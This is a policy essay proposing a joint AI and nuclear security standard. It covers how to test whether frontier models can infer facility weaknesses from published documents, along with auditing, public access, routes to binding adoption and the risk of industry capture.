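Nobody has published a complete joint standard for AI and nuclear security, but several authors have proposed parts of one. Nilsson expects standards written jointly by industry, governments, international organisations and civil society to play a key role. In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Jones (2025) describes current efforts as uncoordinated and insufficiently accountable, and wants nuclear specialists to help turn the companies' separate safety frameworks into agreed standards. NTI has suggested how detailed international guidance should be, and Case Lackner and Kara have suggested what developers and plants should each do. The design below is a synthesis that none of them has endorsed, and its deadlines and pass marks are illustrative.

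### Five choices for the drafters

A joint standard could be split into layers, and three would probably be enough: an international outcome, a national rule and a technical test. A technical group could then replace an outdated test of AI models without asking governments to reopen the rest, whereas a single document could change only as fast as its most cautious signatory allowed. A single document would, however, be easier to find and to keep consistent. NTI complains that readers of the Nuclear Security Series have to go through several webpages to work out how its publications relate, and proposes one online platform for all of them.

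The drafters would also have to decide whether to set outcomes or prescribe measures. NTI prefers outcomes, and Britain already regulates nuclear information this way. Under ONR's classification policy, *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024), operators judge how much harm a leak would cause and write detailed schemes for their own sites. Information that would probably weaken only one layer of a plant's defences is usually "official-sensitive", while detailed information that could help an attacker past several layers is usually "secret". Setting outcomes suits plants that differ from each other. However, ONR warns that inexperienced staff could not classify documents using the policy alone, and a new regulator may have only inexperienced staff.

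Prescribed measures are easier to follow and inspect than required outcomes. They also produce comparable results, which matters more for AI models than for nuclear plants. A sensible compromise is to set required outcomes for plants and prescribe the method for testing models.

The third choice is how much of the standard to keep secret. If everything were public, any country could use the standard and any critic could check it, but attackers could also read the test questions. A restricted annex would protect the questions, but it could leak from any government that received it, and campaigners could not read or challenge it. The restricted part should therefore be small. The method, the scoring rules and some practice material could be public. Testers would keep the current questions secret until they retired them, mainly because a model that had seen them in training would get an inflated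 score. Each state would keep the facts about its own plants to itself.

Self-assessment is the cheapest way to check compliance and keeps secrets inside the organisation, but it depends on the organisation's honesty. For testing a plant's defences, NTI suggests a middle course in which the unit managing the tests is independent of the one running security. Outside auditors are more independent still, unless the company they audit chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. Some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew their measurements might be repeated. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

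AI developers could similarly pay into a fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. At first it might have only two or three qualified teams to choose from.

The last choice is when to revise the standard. ONR's classification policy dates from October 2024 and is due for review in October 2029. Fixed dates help a regulator plan, but AI models can change a great deal between them. The alternative is a trigger, such as a new model that does much better on the shared test. But a trigger fails if nobody runs the test, and a developer that wants to avoid extra work has a reason not to. The standard could combine an annual review with a trigger for earlier ones.

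### Who would do what

The table divides the work among the five groups that would have to do it.

| Party | Main duties | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Run the shared test before releasing a frontier model and report the result; stop models from reconstructing non-public details of facilities | Assigned auditors and the officials who enforce AI law |
| Nuclear operators | Check documents before publishing them; fix weaknesses; put security requirements in contracts with AI suppliers | The competent authority |
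| Competent authorities | Set national limits; inspect operators; update the design basis threat; pass on warnings | Courts, and IAEA reviewers if the state invites them |
| IAEA | Publish the lasting outcome; train small regulators; cover AI in advisory missions | Member states |
| Civil society | Help to write the public test; challenge secrecy decisions; report who has kept their promises | Readers, if each group publishes its funding |

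The developers' duty to report comes first because AI companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond, as Herzog and colleagues point out. The duty also has to be specific because, according to Shaw and colleagues, many AI firms and investors do not yet see nuclear restraint as their responsibility, and many have "heroic expectations" of governments' ability to regulate.

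The table leaves most physical work to operators, as Case Lackner and Kara do, but unlike them it has developers run a test on every frontier model, including open-weight ones, and pay for the audits. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could limit what models can collate, or that the nuclear sector could limit the sensitive information available to models. A joint standard could require some of both.

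A joint standard also needs someone to connect the parties. A shared technical unit could do this by turning developers' test results into short warnings for small regulators. The observatory that Verma and Williams propose could fill this role if it covered security as well as safety.

### From an international outcome to one plant's documents

Before publishing a document about a nuclear facility, its owner should check what a frontier model could infer from it in combination with other public material. This requirement shows how the layers would fit together. Participants in the VCDNP workshops saw risks in regulatory applications, environmental assessments and court papers, and warned that a model might fill in redacted parts. The problem also crosses borders because, as Case Lackner and Kara note, documents about one facility can reveal key facts about another of the same design.

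At the international level, the IAEA could recommend this outcome: "States should ensure that released information about nuclear facilities does not, combined with other available information, materially help an adversary to plan theft or sabotage." This wording extends the idea of sensitive collections in the IAEA's draft guide on information security. Because it does not mention AI, it would not go out of date when the next model is released. The draft guide also notes that other states may value the same information differently, so a state could warn countries with the same reactor design before releasing technical details.

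A national rule could borrow ONR's distinction between one layer of defence and several. Before publishing any document that describes a facility's layout, systems, staffing or transport, operators and public bodies would have to check what an AI model could infer from it. If an inference would weaken one layer, the author would edit the document and check it again. If it would weaken several, only the competent authority could approve publication.

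British operators already have to tell ONR within 24 hours if they suspect a theft, loss or unauthorised disclosure of sensitive nuclear information. It is less clear what they should do when a model infers a secret from public pages without any leak. The national rule should require a report in that case too.

The technical test would use fictional plants like the one described earlier. Suppose testers invent 40 plants, each with one poorly guarded entrance out of ten. They give a model the documents a plant would normally publish and ask it to name the weak entrance. Then they add a construction schedule like one a real operator wants to release.

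| Documents the model receives | Plants where it names the weak entrance |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | About 4 of 40 (10%) |
| The usual public documents | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| The same, plus the full schedule | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| The same, plus the schedule without delivery times | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

If the national limit is a rise of 10 percentage points, the full schedule fails by a wide margin and the edited one passes. A result near the limit would be harder to interpret, since 10 points is four plants out of 40 and could be due to chance. Testers would then need several hundred plants, which a computer could generate from a smaller number of designs that specialists had checked.

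The operator would still have to check the real schedule, and should do so on computers that it or the regulator controls. If it pasted a draft into a public chatbot, the chatbot's company would then hold the document, and the answer might be a usable attack plan.

Staff should run the test many times, as an attacker could. If the model names the real weak entrance in one run out of 50 and scatters its other answers, an attacker cannot tell which answer is right. If it names that entrance 15 times and no other more than five times, the repetition reveals the weakness. Staff should therefore check how the answers cluster as well as how many are correct.

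Each developer would run the test on the fictional plants before releasing a frontier model and send the score to participating authorities. It would also let those authorities use the model in a secure setting, as Anthropic did for the NNSA. They would use it with its safeguards off, since an attacker may find a way around them. The developer would never see the real documents.

For each real document, the audit record would need to include:

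- the document, its date and who wants to publish it;
- the model and version, and whether it could search the web;
- the other public documents in the collection;
- the number of runs, and the results before and after editing;
- the decision, the reasons for it and the official responsible.

A completed record would show an attacker where to look, so it would need at least as much protection as the weakness it describes. An auditor could repeat a random sample of the checks. If an operator had done 200 in a year and 10 were careless, a sample of 20 would miss all 10 about a third of the time, and a sample of 40 would miss them about a tenth of the time. The regulator could publish annual totals of documents released, edited and withheld, in line with NTI's proposal that regulators include judgements of security performance in their annual reports.

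A revision would begin when any new model scored more than 10 points higher in tests on the fictional plants than the model used for the last checks. Operators would then have 60 days to recheck their most sensitive collections. If no new model passed that threshold, they would recheck them once a year. If a new model can find a weak entrance from a schedule that is already public, the operator has to guard that entrance better.

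### When the public needs the document

People who live near a nuclear plant have good reasons to want the same documents. Suppose the construction schedule shows that heavy lorries will pass a primary school. Parents would want the delivery times, but those times also helped the model find the weak entrance. The operator might publish the route and the number of lorries but not the times, and agree with the school that no lorries will pass when children are arriving or leaving.

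Older secrecy rules do little to help officials draw this line. In *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (2004), Reyes asked the US regulator's commissioners to approve guidance for withholding information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to adversaries. He also wanted to keep the regulatory process open. The usefulness test was workable when a person had to make use of each document, but a capable AI model can make some use of almost anything, so the test could now justify withholding most of what a regulator publishes. A test based on how much a document adds to what is already public would make secrecy harder to justify.

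Too much secrecy can cause harm. After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government admitted that it should have released the results of its radiation prediction system from the start. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group, argues that a nuclear programme "shrouded in secrecy" breeds mistrust and undermines security. It wants operators to talk with local people and encourage them to be vigilant. Neighbours who trust the plant are more likely to report suspicious activity, such as a stranger photographing the fence.

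An operator could also misuse the rule to hide an embarrassing safety problem. Anyone refused a document should therefore be able to appeal to somebody outside both the operator and the nuclear regulator, such as a judge or information commissioner with a security clearance. The reviewer would read the full document and the audit record, and consider whether a less heavily edited version would have passed the test. The reviewer might have to decide within 30 days and publish the reasons. A refusal would lapse after two years unless the operator justified it again. Information that people need to protect their health would have to be released in some form, whatever the result of the test.

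People who appeal would still be arguing against evidence they could not see, so it would help if they could influence the general rules. The US regulator has revised its examples of sensitive information to take account of stakeholders' suggestions and questions, according to NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*. Britain once had a public guide to such decisions, ONR's *Finding a Balance* (2014), with tables of what was sensitive and what officials could disclose. ONR's *Finding a Balance* (2021) records that ONR withdrew the guide after new regulations in 2018, but sent a copy to somebody who asked for it under freedom of information law. A new version that covered combinations of documents would give officials and campaigners something to cite.

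### How could it become binding?

Changing a treaty would take too long, and Nilsson thinks the principles in the amended Convention are already general enough to cover AI. Each of the remaining routes reaches some of the parties.

| Route | Who must act | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations or licence conditions | Legislatures and nuclear regulators | Developers of general-purpose AI, which hold no nuclear licence |
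| Supply agreements | Exporting governments and reactor vendors | Countries that build their own plants; plants that need no new contract |
| Procurement | Plants and government departments that buy AI | Developers that do not sell to them; free models |
| Insurance | Insurers of plants and AI companies | Uninsured developers; plants that a state insures itself |
| IAEA circular | A few governments to draft it and others to subscribe | Companies; states that stay out |
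| Peer review missions | The IAEA and a state willing to invite reviewers | States that do not ask; all AI developers |
| AI law | Legislatures and bodies such as the EU's AI Office | Developers outside the jurisdiction or below its size limits; the conduct of nuclear plants |

Licensing is the most direct way to regulate operators, and Britain's system is an example of how to make it flexible. The regulations require operators to protect sensitive nuclear information, defined as information that needs a protective marking under ONR's policy. ONR can therefore change what operators must protect by revising the policy, now in its ninth version, without waiting for new legislation. A short regulation could refer to the shared AI test in the same way. The drawback is that a technical body would gain power over what the law requires, with less scrutiny from elected politicians.

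Supply agreements would be useful for countries building their first reactor. Nilsson reports that many governments have made the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines a condition of their export licences. However, the Group can add to them only if all its members agree. A reactor vendor could act sooner by offering document checks and AI security terms in its own contracts.

If ISO and the IEC adopted the test as a standard, accredited laboratories could certify products against it, and plants could cite the standard in contracts as a precise requirement. Insurers could charge lower premiums to companies that passed, but they would need evidence that passing reduces losses, and there have been no AI-assisted nuclear attacks from which to estimate that effect.

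A circular would let governments subscribe one at a time, as they did for the insider threat programme, and it could commit them to writing the document check into national rules. Peer reviewers could then assess how well a state had done this. Nilsson recommends that reviews cover the management of AI. Peer reviews have limited reach, however. NTI found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested the IAEA's main physical protection review in the past five years. NTI wants INFCIRC/225 to mention such missions for the first time, which might encourage more invitations.

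Among the routes in the table, only AI law puts a legal duty on developers whether or not they want to sell to a plant or a government. The EU could refer to the shared test when it judges whether a company has assessed nuclear risks properly, and the test could count as an industry-consensus best practice under California's SB 53. Berke and colleagues go further, arguing that developers' legal and financial obligations should reflect the priority of preventing extinction.

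The most practical way to adopt the standard is to bind operators through licence conditions and developers through AI law, starting in a few countries that have both. The other routes could then extend the standard to importers, buyers and states that prefer a voluntary commitment.

### Could wealthy companies take control of it?

Large developers would know the most about the models under discussion, and might choose a test that suited their own products. Nuclear operators also have interests, since they would initially decide which of their own documents to withhold.

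Voting rules can reduce the risk that one group dominates a joint standard. The Forest Stewardship Council, which has certified timber since the 1990s, gives business, environmental and social groups a third of the votes each, however many members they have. It also splits each third equally between members from richer and poorer countries. But equal votes do not guarantee strict standards. Greenpeace International, a founding member, left in 2018 because it no longer thought the scheme reliably protected forests.

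A body that maintained the nuclear test could give developers, operators, governments and civil society a quarter of the votes each, and require a majority in every group. No group could impose a test on the others, but any group could block a new one. Developers might do so to keep an outdated test that their models passed. To prevent this, the technical unit's draft could take effect for one year if the groups did not agree within 90 days.

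Participants would still have unequal money and information. The fund that paid for audits could also pay for civil society groups to attend and to hire technical advisers. The technical unit would need its own access to models, or it would have to trust the developers' account of what the models can do. These rules would hinder capture and make it easier to detect, but they could not rule it out in a field with so few independent experts.

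### Would agreement make it too weak?

Companies and governments may sign a joint standard only if it requires little of them, and then cite their signature as evidence that they are responsible. One warning comes from Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry began in the late 1980s after the Bhopal disaster in India. The programme at first had no outside audits or penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside it.

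Weak terms can be hard to spot because they may lie in a number or a definition, and the requirement would sound just as strict in a press release. In the example of the construction schedule, raising the limit from 10 points to 50 would let the full schedule through, since it added 45. Running the check on a two-year-old model or leaving planning applications out of the collection would also let it through.

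Negotiators could guard against this by testing the text before agreeing to it. Specialists would prepare a set of fictional documents, some clearly dangerous and some clearly harmless, and publish how many of each a proposed rule would stop. If a concession let half the dangerous documents through, its supporters would have to defend that result in public. The test would also show if a rule was so strict that it blocked harmless documents.

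Drafters may still have to choose between a strict standard with few members and a loose one with many. A strict standard would be the better start. Three regulators and two developers could show within a year whether document checks find real weaknesses, and operators could fix those weaknesses even if nobody else joined. A loose standard with fifty signatories would be difficult to tighten, because many would resist stricter terms than the ones they had signed. A strict standard would leave out many open-weight developers at first, so its members would have to test those developers' models themselves after release.
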